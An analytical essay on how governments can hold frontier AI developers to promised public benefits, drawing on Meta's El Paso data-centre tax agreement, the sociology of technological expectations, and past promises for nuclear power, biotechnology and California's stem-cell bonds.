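# Holding frontier AI developers accountable for the public benefits they promise

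## What AI developers promise and what they receive

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. They tell governments and the public that their work will benefit people outside the company through cures, scientific progress, jobs, cheaper electricity or a share in new wealth. A public statement like this is a benefit promise, whether a developer makes it or an official makes it on the developer's behalf. Developers also need permissions, which are decisions by public bodies to grant them such things as tax relief, power for their data centres, consent to change their legal form, or lighter rules. Sometimes a public body attaches a benefit condition, a term that makes all or part of a permission depend on delivery of a stated benefit. It is difficult to hold developers to their promises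 largely because a promise can help a developer win a permission without becoming a condition of it.

### Fifty jobs in El Paso

In December 2023 the city council of El Paso, Texas, approved a contract with Wurldwide LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. The company was considering about 1,000 acres of city land for a data centre, the kind of facility used to train and run AI models. Under the *Tax Abatement Agreement*, the city forgoes 80 per cent of the property tax on the new buildings and equipment for ten years in each of up to five phases of construction. On its *Data Centers* page, the city values the combined city and county incentives at about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all five. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, attributes roughly $73 million of the first-phase total to the city and $36 million to the county.

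The exchange has six parts, and they recur in every case of this kind.

| Part | In the El Paso agreement |
|---|---|
| Who promises | Wurldwide LLC, for Meta |
| What | At least $800 million of investment, and 50 full-time jobs at or above the area's median wage |
| To whom | The city alone; residents acquire no rights under the contract |
| For which permission | An 80 per cent cut in city property tax |
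| By when | Investment within seven years of the first footings; jobs within four years after that |
| What follows failure | Investment missed: the city may terminate and recover the tax it gave up. Jobs missed: less relief, or none, for that year |

The agreement does not oblige the company to create the jobs, or even to build, but the company can lose relief if it creates too few. The penalty is steep but applies only to that year. After giving notice and waiting 180 days, the city can cut the 80 per cent abatement by eight percentage points for each missing job, so 45 jobs would leave 40 per cent, 41 jobs would leave 8 per cent, and 40 or fewer would leave nothing. The company does not have to repay earlier relief because of a jobs shortfall.

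The dates weaken the jobs condition more than the penalty does. If the footings went in at the start of 2026 and the first building opens in 2028, when Meta expects to bring capacity online, the abatement could begin in 2029. The jobs condition would not bind until early 2037, after the first phase had used eight of its ten years of relief. The condition also stays at 50 jobs across all five phases, while the agreement sets no ceiling on the investment that can earn relief within a phase. Meta has since raised its planned spending from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). The city's page still describes a $1.5 billion project, so its estimate of the tax forgone is probably too low.

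Even for the commitment in the first row of the table, the company responsible for the 50 jobs in 2037 may not be the one that promised them. On 28 July Meta (2026) announced that funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock would own 80 per cent of the venture that holds the campus. Meta will lease the site back for an initial four years, with options that could extend the lease to twenty. The 2023 agreement allows the company to transfer its obligations to a future owner or lessee by written notice, without the city's consent, and releases it from any obligation it transfers.

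### How far a promise can be checked

Some promises can be checked by counting. In its July announcement, Meta put the campus at 300 operational jobs once complete and more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak. Anyone with the payroll could check those numbers, given a definition of a job. The announcement doesn't include one, but the tax agreement does. Under the agreement, a job must be based at the site, be full-time under the employer's own policy, and pay at least the local median and never less than $16.43 an hour, or about $34,000 a year. The city's page promises "high-wage" roles, and Meta may well pay far more than the minimum, but the contract guarantees only the minimum. The city learns the number of jobs from a report that the company itself compiles. It may inspect only the buildings, at most once a year and with no more than two employees.

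Other promises are measurable but hard to attribute. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (18 August 2026) describes an effort to speed up drug development from end to end. The experiment in the post is easy to score. Anthropic's Claude models designed small proteins meant to bind to 15 targets, two outside laboratories made and tested them, and the designs worked against 14. Depending on the set-up, between 22 and 35 per cent of individual designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent.

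That result is still far from a medicine. Anthropic notes that proteins of this type are not a standard form of drug, that a good binder is only the first step, and that many of the delays in drug development come from policy and operations. Claude also did its work by running specialist design programs that other researchers had built. If new drugs reach patients sooner in the 2030s, statisticians will be able to measure the change, but it will be harder to divide the credit among Claude, those programs, rival developers and any reform of drug approval. A government that had granted something in return for faster cures would need to know how much each contributed.

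The last group of promises is open-ended. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) restated its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "benefits all of humanity". Days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, the company's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), added the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Progress could be measured by counting accounts, but they set no date and no minimum for what a personal AGI must be able to do. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI's language with that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and finds the aspirations remarkably similar.

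Developers sometimes group promises from opposite ends of this scale. In its economic blueprint of early 2025, OpenAI called shared prosperity "as near and measurable" as the jobs and growth that would come from building AI infrastructure. The jobs can be counted, but whether prosperity is shared depends on who gets the rest of the gains. Larger promised benefits tend to be harder to check. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth far more than fifty jobs in El Paso, but it would be much harder to write into a contract.

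### Four permissions and who grants them

Developers seek four main kinds of permission, from different officials.

Regulatory restraint comes mostly from legislatures, which can decline to pass a rule, soften it, or stop a lower level of government from making its own (preemption). OpenAI wants Congress to create a comprehensive federal framework for the safety of the most advanced models and, with that in place, to preempt state laws on the same risks. Cities can grant restraint too. In the El Paso agreement, which also included a subsidy, the city agreed not to add or change rules to target the data-centre industry, and its staff may not recommend new taxes aimed at it.

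A subsidy comes from the public body that gives up the revenue or spends the money. In Texas, cities and counties can abate their own property taxes, and the state legislature created a separate exemption from state sales tax for qualifying data centres.

State utility commissions decide most energy approvals, and the developer is often not the applicant. El Paso Electric, the local utility, applies to the Public Utility Commission of Texas for approval to build a power plant or a transmission line. Keeping a developer's promises about customers' bills therefore depends on a company that did not make them.

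State attorneys general decide whether to consent to a corporate restructuring when a charity's assets are at stake. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its 2025 plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests.

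With permissions split this way, one body often cannot enforce a promise made to another. Jurisdiction is one reason. El Paso's officials explain on the city's page that utilities and state regulators control electricity rates, and that state and federal agencies control emissions from generators; the city can intervene in a utility's filing, but it does not decide the outcome. Contract law is the other reason. Only the parties can enforce the tax agreement, so neither a resident nor the utility commission can sue if promised jobs are not created. A default under it does not count as a default under the companion economic development agreement that the city signed with the same company. Amendments must be in writing, signed by both sides and approved by the council, so a promise in a later press release does not become part of the agreement.

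By 2026, El Paso residents objected to the project's demands on water, power and the environment, but the tax relief does not depend on any of these. Meta may terminate the tax agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas the City of El Paso (2026) announced in April that terminating the agreements without cause could expose it to more than $1 billion in liability. In June the city manager and city attorney ruled out simply cancelling, in the City of El Paso's *City Manager and City Attorney Statement on Meta Agreement* (2026). The mayor feared the stigma of a city that does not honour its deals, according to KVIA's *City of El Paso says it can’t ‘simply cancel’ agreement with Meta* (2026). Council members then voted five to three against trying to reopen negotiations, according to KRWG's *El Paso residents angry over data center deal and more* (2026).

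The city has some reason for caution, since it projects more than $400 million in tax revenue from the project over 25 years, on land that previously yielded no property tax, and investors need some assurance that a new council will not rewrite the terms. But the city gave that assurance for 35 years in exchange for a jobs condition that may not bind for the first decade.

### Predictions, pledges and contract terms

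A prediction states what the speaker expects, a pledge commits the speaker to do something, and a contract term gives another party a remedy if the agreed outcome does not happen. All three can include the same number, and they can look alike in a press report.

Predictions can usually be recognised by their wording. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) states that AI "has the potential to dramatically accelerate" scientific discovery, and nobody breaks a promise if it doesn't. A prediction with a date is still a prediction, as when Altman and Pachocki write of an internal belief that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. A commitment can also lack a date. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, refers to a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to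 resilience against AI's risks, and links the foundation's resources to OpenAI's restructuring. Taylor gives no date by which the foundation will have spent the money. The dated figure, at least $1 billion over the next year across a wider set of programmes, is only what the foundation "expects" to invest.

Abilene, also in Texas, is the first site in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the 57 jobs promised there were a guaranteed minimum, while the local development corporation expected about 100 from the first phase alone. By September, OpenAI's partner Oracle (2025) expected more than 25,000 onsite jobs across Abilene, a nearby expansion and three other sites. The larger numbers may prove right, but only the 57 jobs were guaranteed.

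In its letter to the El Paso council of 9 June 2026, Meta (2026) pledges more than 300 operational jobs and $10 billion of investment, but says its agreements with the city and county require 50 jobs and $800 million. Meta describes its commitments as "not aspirational" because binding agreements formalise them, yet those agreements cover only about one in six of the pledged jobs. Meta also intends to match the site's electricity use with new clean power, but The Texas Tribune reported that under the incentive deal the company "shall not be obligated to pursue" alternative sources such as solar.

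A public body with the relevant authority can make a developer's voluntary pledge binding. OpenAI commits to paying its own way on energy, so that its operations do not raise other people's electricity prices. It also supports requiring state utility commissions to adopt large-load tariffs, special terms for very large electricity customers, under which data centres would be required to pay the additional costs they cause.

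Safety commitments are separate from promises of public benefit. They concern the harm a developer's systems might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a company could keep all of them without delivering any jobs or cures. The state laws on frontier AI that OpenAI endorses, in California, New York and Illinois, cover risk evaluations, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so complying with them is no evidence that a developer has delivered a promised benefit. The two kinds of commitment sometimes overlap, as when the OpenAI Foundation offers money for biosecurity, which is a promised benefit even though its purpose is safety.

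Public bodies can give a benefit promise legal force in several ways. A clawback lets a government recover a subsidy when the recipient misses an agreed target. Texas does this with its sales-tax exemption, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state had audited 20 of 138 qualified data centres and found six in breach, at least four of them over jobs. A benefit-sharing agreement gives the public or a community a stated share of a project's money, access or services. KVIA's *City Council to vote to begin negotiating Community Benefits Agreement* describes an attempt to obtain one after the main permission had been granted, in a proposal that would have sought local hiring for Meta's 300 jobs. A conditional licence lets a regulator fine the holder, or limit or withdraw its right to operate, if it fails to meet stated obligations.

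## How promises about a technology gather support

Officials usually grant a permission long before anyone can measure the benefit, as El Paso did with Meta's tax relief. In the meantime, people act on what they expect. The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how such beliefs form and what they lead people to do. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations drive many new ventures, especially before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying although nobody has shown that the product is useful.

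Sociologists in this field use the word "promise" more loosely than most people do. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) starts from an online argument about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, called it a promise when the researcher David Keith described the technique as cheap and technically easy. Keith did not see what promise he had made. Nerlich explains that a promise in ordinary speech creates an obligation and can be broken, while in the sociologists' sense it indicates potential, as when someone calls a young pianist promising. A developer can benefit from the ambiguity, because a statement about potential may win the support people normally give to a commitment.

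### The promise-requirement cycle

Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, developed the field's best-known model. His central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that people turn promises into requirements at several connected levels.

The cycle begins with a promise broad enough to interest people who want different things. If funders, firms and regulators accept it, they start to treat the technology as something that ought to come about, and they turn the promise into a list of necessary tasks, with budgets and milestones. Later they compare the results with the milestones. A success makes the next promise easier to believe. After a shortfall, promoters may improve the technology, lower the target, move the date or find a new use for what they have, and the cycle starts again from the revised promise.

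Van Lente and Arie Rip give an example in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back, so it can take salt out of seawater or waste out of blood. Scientists and engineers could work on such barriers for separate purposes. Under the label "membrane technology", their efforts became one field with a general promise of better ways to separate substances across many industries. Once funders and firms accepted that the field existed and had a future, they could set up programmes for it and expect results, and researchers had a reason to present their own work as part of it. A membrane that clogged too quickly could then count as a problem for the next project rather than a reason to doubt the field. As the paper's subtitle, *From Rhetorics to Social Reality*, indicates, people talked about the field before they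 organised it.

A requirement can become so familiar that people mistake it for a fact of nature. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, the innovation scholar Pierre-Benoît Joly treats it as an extreme case, because engineers derive today's tasks from the promise of the next generation of chips. Calling it a law makes it sound inescapable, although it holds only while companies keep investing money and effort.

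Van Lente's requirements are social, not legal. People who expect the work may withdraw their support if it does not come, but they cannot sue. The tasks also do not always fall on whoever made the promise. In El Paso, most of the firm obligations that the cycle produced fell on the public side. Once the city had accepted Meta's data centre, the local utility had to plan for its power and the city had to keep its terms stable, while Meta remained free to leave.

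A council can check a specific promise, such as whether one building will employ fifty people, but a shortfall there would hardly count against the general promise that AI will make everyone richer. According to Joly, people do not normally test such general promises. General promises can still lose credibility when enough of the specific promises beneath them fail, as happened to biotechnology after gene therapy disappointed.

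### Expectations that change the outcome

Sociologists call an expectation "performative" when expressing it helps bring about the future it describes. The standard reference is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, by Borup, Brown, van Lente et al. (2006). Expectations attract the allies a project needs, such as investors, regulators and users, then define their roles and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas", according to a passage Nerlich quotes from the field's founding literature.

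Joly compares this with a bank run, in which depositors who expect a collapse withdraw their money and so cause one. With technologies the effect can be beneficial, because early adoption may improve a technology. Other firms make products that work with it, larger output lowers the cost of each unit, producers and users learn from experience, and in some cases each new user makes it more valuable to the others. The same process can deprive a rival technology of support. Joly's example is farm research, where investment in genetically modified crops left little room for ecological methods that might also have succeeded, though nobody can now say how well they would have done with the same support.

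Shared expectations also help people coordinate more easily than a contract could. *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) summarises the sociologist Jens Beckert's argument that imagined futures give people a common focus and free them to try things that present conditions would rule out. People fight over these imagined futures because they also influence who gets resources. A toolmaker and a chip designer who believe the same forecast can each invest early enough to be ready for the other. Even if the forecast is too optimistic, both may be better off than if each had waited for proof.

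However, belief in a technology does not guarantee that it will work as promised. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares two periods of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, one in the 1970s and one around 2000. In both, the vision suited the mood of the time and drew on hopes for other technologies that would make hydrogen practical. People committed themselves to overly optimistic expectations and became disillusioned when these could not be met. More generally, Joly points out that genes, electrons and consumers may not behave as a technology's promoters expect.

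These limits affect some of AI's promised benefits more than others. A forecast of large investment in data centres can attract the money that makes it true. A forecast that AI will cure Alzheimer's can also attract money and researchers, but the treatment must still work in patients. A public body that accepts investment as evidence of the benefit may therefore be measuring little more than how many people believed the promise.

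### How a technology becomes the necessary answer

Joly adds an account of the argument that promoters make to a wide audience. It starts with a problem that people already recognise, and the more urgent they think it is, the more attractive the promise becomes. The promoter then presents the technology as the solution. To be credible, the claim needs support from specialists and a promoter with a good record or good connections. It also needs legitimacy, meaning that people see a good reason to give up other options. Promoters have usually appealed to the idea of progress for that reason. If rivals are ahead or people are suffering now, there seems to be no time to compare alternatives, so what began as one option among several comes to look necessary.

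Joly quotes a December 2004 speech by a United States Under Secretary of Commerce about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The official said it might feed the hungry, restore sight and hearing, clean up pollution and lengthen life, among other things. Given that potential, the official argued, "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" progress in the field. In that passage, the official gave no evidence that nanotechnology would do any of these things, or do them better than existing methods. The argument relied on the size of the possible benefit, and it shifted the burden of proof from the people making the promise to anyone who wanted to slow the field down.

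Who advocates a promise matters as much as the argument for it. Joly warns that roles become confused when public officials advocate a promise, because those officials are also supposed to protect the public interest if something goes wrong. City officials who have announced thousands of jobs on a company's behalf will find it awkward to report that the jobs did not appear.

Large promises also tend to provoke large fears. Nanotechnology's promoters found themselves debating "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves without limit, which had little to do with what laboratories were working on. Debate over extreme hopes and fears can draw attention away from more ordinary questions about a technology.

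### Organisations that trade in expectations

Like developers and officials, some intermediaries make forecasts. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, examine intermediaries that specialise in producing and selling knowledge about the future, and call them promissory organisations. Their main example is the industry analyst, a consultant whom companies pay for advice on which technologies to buy.

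Gartner, one of the largest such firms, publishes the "hype cycle", a curve that shows attention to a technology rising to a peak of excitement, dropping into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovering as the technology proves useful. A company can use a technology's position on the curve to decide when to invest. Joly objects that the curve makes disappointment look natural. If every technology passes through a trough, a missed promise needs no explanation and nobody has to answer for it. The curve also suggests that recovery will come, though some technologies never recover.

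Analysts can also act as a check, since clients who pay for their advice want to know which claims are weak. But those clients are buyers and investors, so analysts have no particular reason to find out whether a town got its promised jobs or whether patients got cheaper medicine.

### What studies of AI have found

Researchers who apply these ideas to AI have mostly studied what its promoters publish. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, in *Talking AI into Being* (2022), compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found a strikingly similar story in all four, in which AI is coming, it will disrupt everything, other countries are racing ahead and the state must lead. The strategies differed more in their visions of the society AI would serve. Documents like these also allocate money and set rules.

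*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks at companies instead. Barkett closely read and then compared two essays from the autumn of 2024. *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is about a thousand words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about ten thousand. Barkett found four features that the essays share despite their difference in style.

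Both writers distance themselves from hype before making enormous claims. Amodei worries about sounding like a propagandist, then describes the end of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both make AI's arrival seem inevitable, as when Altman reduces decades of research choices and investment to "deep learning worked". They admit risks but, in Barkett's reading, never scale back the claims that follow. Both also make their companies seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

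Barkett concludes that the resemblance comes at least partly from the position the two companies share, since rivals would normally want to sound different. This is possible, but two essays are weak evidence for it. Altman's essay appeared weeks before the other, and Barkett accepts that imitation or common market pressures may explain some of the likeness. Lévesque finds similar language at Google DeepMind, which extends the pattern to another company but doesn't explain it. A better test would include a company in the same position that writes differently, but Barkett found none to compare.

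Some of the readings are also open to dispute. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including human institutions, the speed of experiments and the need for data. Barkett accepts that the list is a real attempt at analysis but argues that it makes optimistic numbers look calculated. Another reader could take the list at face value, as the reason Amodei predicts that biology will speed up tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Close reading cannot establish which interpretation is right.

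*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on a wider set of statements and documents from people promoting AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that "deep hype" can keep attracting money and attention without being tested because it concerns the transformation of civilisation at some undefined future date. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades within a few years. The uncertainties that sustain deep hype fall into two groups. The first covers what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would earn money. The second covers its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, ethics and human survival.

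In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. No outcome could contradict an open-ended forecast like Amodei's. But Belsunces Gonçalves goes too far in calling such promises nearly impossible to verify. Legg's forecast has a date and a probability. One result cannot prove a 50 per cent forecast wrong, but people can score a forecaster's record over many such forecasts.

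None of these studies shows that a promise caused an official to do anything. Barkett says explicitly that the method reveals how the essays work as texts, and that finding out whether they persuaded anyone would take different evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves is less careful. The paper credits a wave of media coverage to a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, but it is inconsistent about their order, which an account of influence needs to get right. It places the letter six days after the hearing, yet dates it to 22 March, eight weeks before.

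Even if the promises came first, a government that already wanted to support its AI industry may have borrowed them to justify a decision it had made for other reasons. To find out whether promises influenced a decision or only justified it, a researcher would have to study how officials made the decision as well as the texts. Staff memos written before a council vote might show which claims officials relied on. Comparing similar projects in different towns, where some developers promised a great deal and others very little, would be better still. If the towns offered the same tax relief either way, the promises probably mattered less than the sociologists suppose.

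The promise-requirement cycle needs this kind of test because it can describe almost any history after the fact. Scholars can say that the promise gathered support if a technology succeeds, and that people revised or abandoned the promise if it fails. They also tend to study technologies that attracted attention, which makes promises look more necessary than they are. Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run production lines, spread through factories with far less public excitement than robots did.

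### Judging a promise before the outcome

Nobody can know in advance which promises will come true, but an official can examine how they were made. A promise is useful if other people can tell from it what to do next and what result would count against it. The measure of success also has to match the promised benefit. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI for their own purposes as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that figure, but it would not measure whether people outside the two companies had gained.

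An official can also check the claim that no alternative exists. During the French debate over genetically modified crops, supporters accused activists of keeping a treatment from children with cystic fibrosis by opposing a modified maize that produced an enzyme the children needed. According to Joly, it later emerged that there were other ways to make the enzyme. An official could have asked about alternatives before the maize was ready, without predicting whether it would work.

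Another sign is that promoters tell different audiences different things. Joly notes that they describe a technology as revolutionary when they want investment or patents, and as nothing unusual when people worry about its safety. Belsunces Gonçalves finds that Altman has suggested the world will go on mostly as before after AGI, while assuring investors that the technology will deliver their returns. The two statements can be reconciled, but a regulator who had read only one would be badly informed. Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells a legislature takes no technical knowledge.

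Caveats deserve the same scrutiny. Barkett tests an admission of uncertainty by asking whether it narrows the claims that follow or introduces a real alternative. A developer's concession that drug trials take years fails this test if the developer still predicts cures by the same date.

These checks would count against some promises that turn out well. The promise of membrane technology was broad too, and early promises often have to be, because nobody yet knows which uses will work. Joly sees no ready-made rule for when to choose, because a government that waits for proof may leave a good technology without support, while one that commits early may be stuck with a poor one. How strict the checks should be depends on what the developer wants in return. A vague promise may be good enough for a small research grant that ends after two years, but it is a weak basis for 35 years of guaranteed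 terms, which a city cannot easily take back once it has learned more.

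## What became of the promises made for earlier technologies

In the United States, officials and campaigners promised in the 1950s that atomic electricity would be cheap, around 2000 that medicine would be transformed, and in 2004 that stem-cell research would earn back its cost. Each time, the public paid early, and the benefits were smaller than it had been led to expect, came later or took a different form. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheap faster than almost any forecaster predicted.

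### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children" could expect electricity at home "too cheap to meter". Strauss did not name the source of this power, and people have argued for decades about which one he meant. All commercial reactors use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Fusion, which joins light ones, has yet to supply a commercial power station. In 2003 Donald Hintz, then chairman of the industry's trade body, complained that the phrase had "plagued" nuclear power and said that Strauss had meant fusion.

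Strauss's forecast of power "too cheap to meter" was much more likely about fission than fusion. He championed a classified fusion programme, and a 1980 industry article argued that he meant fusion but could not name it in public. Thomas Wellock, historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support this theory in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The rest of the speech dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast, adding that the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. The Atlantic Council (2018) also cites a newspaper interview, one day after the speech, in which Strauss applied the phrase to the coming fission reactors.

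Strauss presented it only as a prediction. "A serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions," he told the writers, before offering several in a personal capacity. Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of a Cleveland company called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even with free fuel, someone would have to pay for the power stations, the wires and the staff.

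Nuclear power received generous public support, but little of it was due to the slogan. Congress had opened the industry to private companies about two weeks before the speech. The Atomic Energy Commission then paid for most of the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying power in 1957. That year, Congress also capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, with the government covering $500 million of that.

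Nuclear reactors now produce nearly a fifth of American electricity, and utilities still charge customers for each unit they use. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Customers bore much of the difference, since state regulators usually let utilities recover construction costs through their rates. Customers on Long Island kept paying for Shoreham, a plant that cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation. Investors also lost money when a public power consortium in Washington State defaulted in 1983 on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to build two reactors it never finished.

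The reactors also emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, a benefit that Strauss did not mention and that hardly anyone in 1954 would have thought to promise.

### The biotechnology revolution

Many people promised a revolution in medicine, but they did not agree on a date for it. In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Congress was then doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. In Britain, according to BioEdge, Tony Blair made biotechnology a key element of science policy.

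In *The myth of the biotech revolution*, Nightingale and Martin (2004) reasoned that a revolution in drug discovery ought to be visible in what the industry produced. They examined several measures of output and found that a range of them had not kept pace with spending on research and development. They concluded that medical biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had. In a longer assessment with the same title, Hopkins, Martin, Nightingale and colleagues (2007) again found no evidence of a revolution and called the idea a misleading basis for policy.

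Spending is an imperfect measure. Trials may cost more because regulators ask for more evidence, or because chemists found the easy drugs first, and the results might have been even worse without biotechnology. The test also came early, since a medicine often takes more than ten years to develop and few drugs on sale in 2004 could have benefited from genome research.

The later record is better, though it fits the researchers' description of slow change. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. That decline has since levelled off. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre approved 18 new drugs in 2007, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Messenger RNA vaccines, which researchers had worked towards for three decades, reached the public within a year of the first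 Covid-19 cases. Regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023.

One part of the genomic promise came true early. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $95 million in 2001 to about $500 by 2022. Treatments for common diseases came much more slowly, because sequencing was only one of the steps between a laboratory and a patient. Similarly, cheap nuclear fuel did not make electricity free, because fuel was only one of the costs of producing it.

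Nobody had promised to repay anything if the revolution came late, so the cost of the delay is hard to add up. Taxpayers and investors paid for research based on an optimistic timetable, and patients waited. Nightingale and Martin wrote elsewhere that unrealistic expectations cause "poor investment decisions, misplaced hope, and distorted priorities", and distract people from what they already know about preventing illness.

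### California's stem-cell bonds

Proposition 71 is easier to judge, because its supporters published figures. In November 2004 Californians approved the measure with 59 per cent of the vote, agreeing to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and to create an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to award the money. President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, and supporters presented the measure as a way round the restriction. They spent $35 million on the campaign, according to Capitol Weekly's *Kudos, criticism mark California stem cell agency as it turns 20*. In one television advertisement the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, told viewers that the effort "could save the life of someone you love".

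The campaign also commissioned a forecast. *Economic Impact Analysis Proposition 71 California Stem Cell Research and Cures Initiative* (Baker and Deal, 2004) estimated that the bonds would cost the state $5.4 billion with interest and bring it $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion by 2039, when the state would finish repaying them.

| Gain to the state | Forecast | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower state health spending | $3.4 billion to $6.9 billion | New therapies cut the cost of six conditions by 1 to 2 per cent |
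| Taxes from private biotechnology | $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion | The state's life-science industry grows 2.5 to 5 per cent larger than it otherwise would |
| Royalties | $537 million to $1.1 billion | Grant recipients earn enough from their inventions to owe the state a share |
| Taxes from the research spending itself | $240 million | CIRM spends the money |

Only the last row was close to certain, and it covered less than 5 per cent of the cost. The largest row required a saving of only 1 per cent, but the six conditions included stroke, heart attack, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, and the savings had to begin between five and fifteen years after the start. The percentages were assumptions, and Baker and Deal acknowledged that most of the therapies had yet to be shown to work. They also added the sums without discounting, so a dollar saved in 2039 counted as much as a dollar spent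 in 2010.

Lewis's *FY 26-27 Research Budget* (2026), a presentation to CIRM's board, reports that the state had received $17.6 million in royalties by 31 March 2026. That is about 3 per cent of the lower forecast, three-fifths of the way through the period. One successful drug could still raise the total substantially, but the income has been irregular. The first cheque, for $190,345.87, came in February 2018 and went into the state's general fund, which is not reserved for medicine (California Stem Cell Report, 2018). CIRM's *Independent Auditor's Reports* (2026) show no licensing revenue for the year to June 2024.

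CIRM has received much more money back in other ways, but very little of it is a return on research. Lewis lists $572 million in recovered funds. According to the board meeting transcript (CIRM, 2026), this is award money that recipients did not need or that CIRM kept when a project ended early. Borrowers have also repaid $77.8 million in loans and interest.

Royalties are low partly because of the formula. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 17 § 100408*, a grant recipient owes the state a percentage of its net licensing revenue above a threshold:

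state's percentage = 25 × (CIRM's funding of the invention ÷ funding from all sources)

The threshold was $500,000 when the first cheque arrived. If CIRM had paid for half of an invention that earned $10.5 million in licence fees, the state would receive 12.5 per cent of the $10 million above the threshold, or $1.25 million. To produce $537 million through licensing alone, recipients would need more than $2.1 billion in fees above the threshold, even if CIRM had paid for every invention in full.

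Nearly all of the royalties so far come from one deal. Gilead Sciences paid $4.7 billion for Forty Seven, a company built on Stanford research that CIRM had supported with $15 million directly and $30 million indirectly. By 2020 the sale had brought $67 million to Stanford and $191 million to the researcher Irv Weissman, according to Capitol Weekly's *State stem cell agency's first royalties*. The state received $15.6 million, a third of one per cent of the price. Jeff Sheehy, then a member of CIRM's board, complained in 2020 that state law barred California from holding equity as a venture capitalist would. The company's main drug later failed, and Gilead stopped developing it for blood cancers in 2024.

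Therapies have also been slow to arrive. In March 2026 the FDA approved Kresladi, a gene therapy for a rare and often fatal immune disorder in children. It was the first approved treatment that CIRM had helped fund. CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved to treat* (2026) puts the agency's contribution at $5.87 million, for a trial site in Los Angeles that treated six of the nine patients. All nine were alive a year after treatment. The benefit to their families is enormous, but perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the disease, and it is not one of the six conditions in the forecast. The treatment will probably cost millions of dollars, according to Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy*. CIRM requires the company, Rocket Pharmaceuticals, to provide a path to access for Californians.

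A cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, looked like a possible second approval in 2026. CIRM had put $3.4 million into it. In November the FDA rejected it for the second time and accused its maker, Capricor, of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

The research achieved more than the number of approvals suggests. In a trial of another CIRM-backed gene therapy, for the immune disorder known as bubble baby disease, all 62 patients survived, and 96 per cent had a lasting recovery of their immune systems. For those families, the research delivered much of what the campaign had promised. But Orchard Therapeutics, which held the licence, dropped the treatment in favour of others it thought more profitable, and refused to provide it for compassionate use to more than 20 children.

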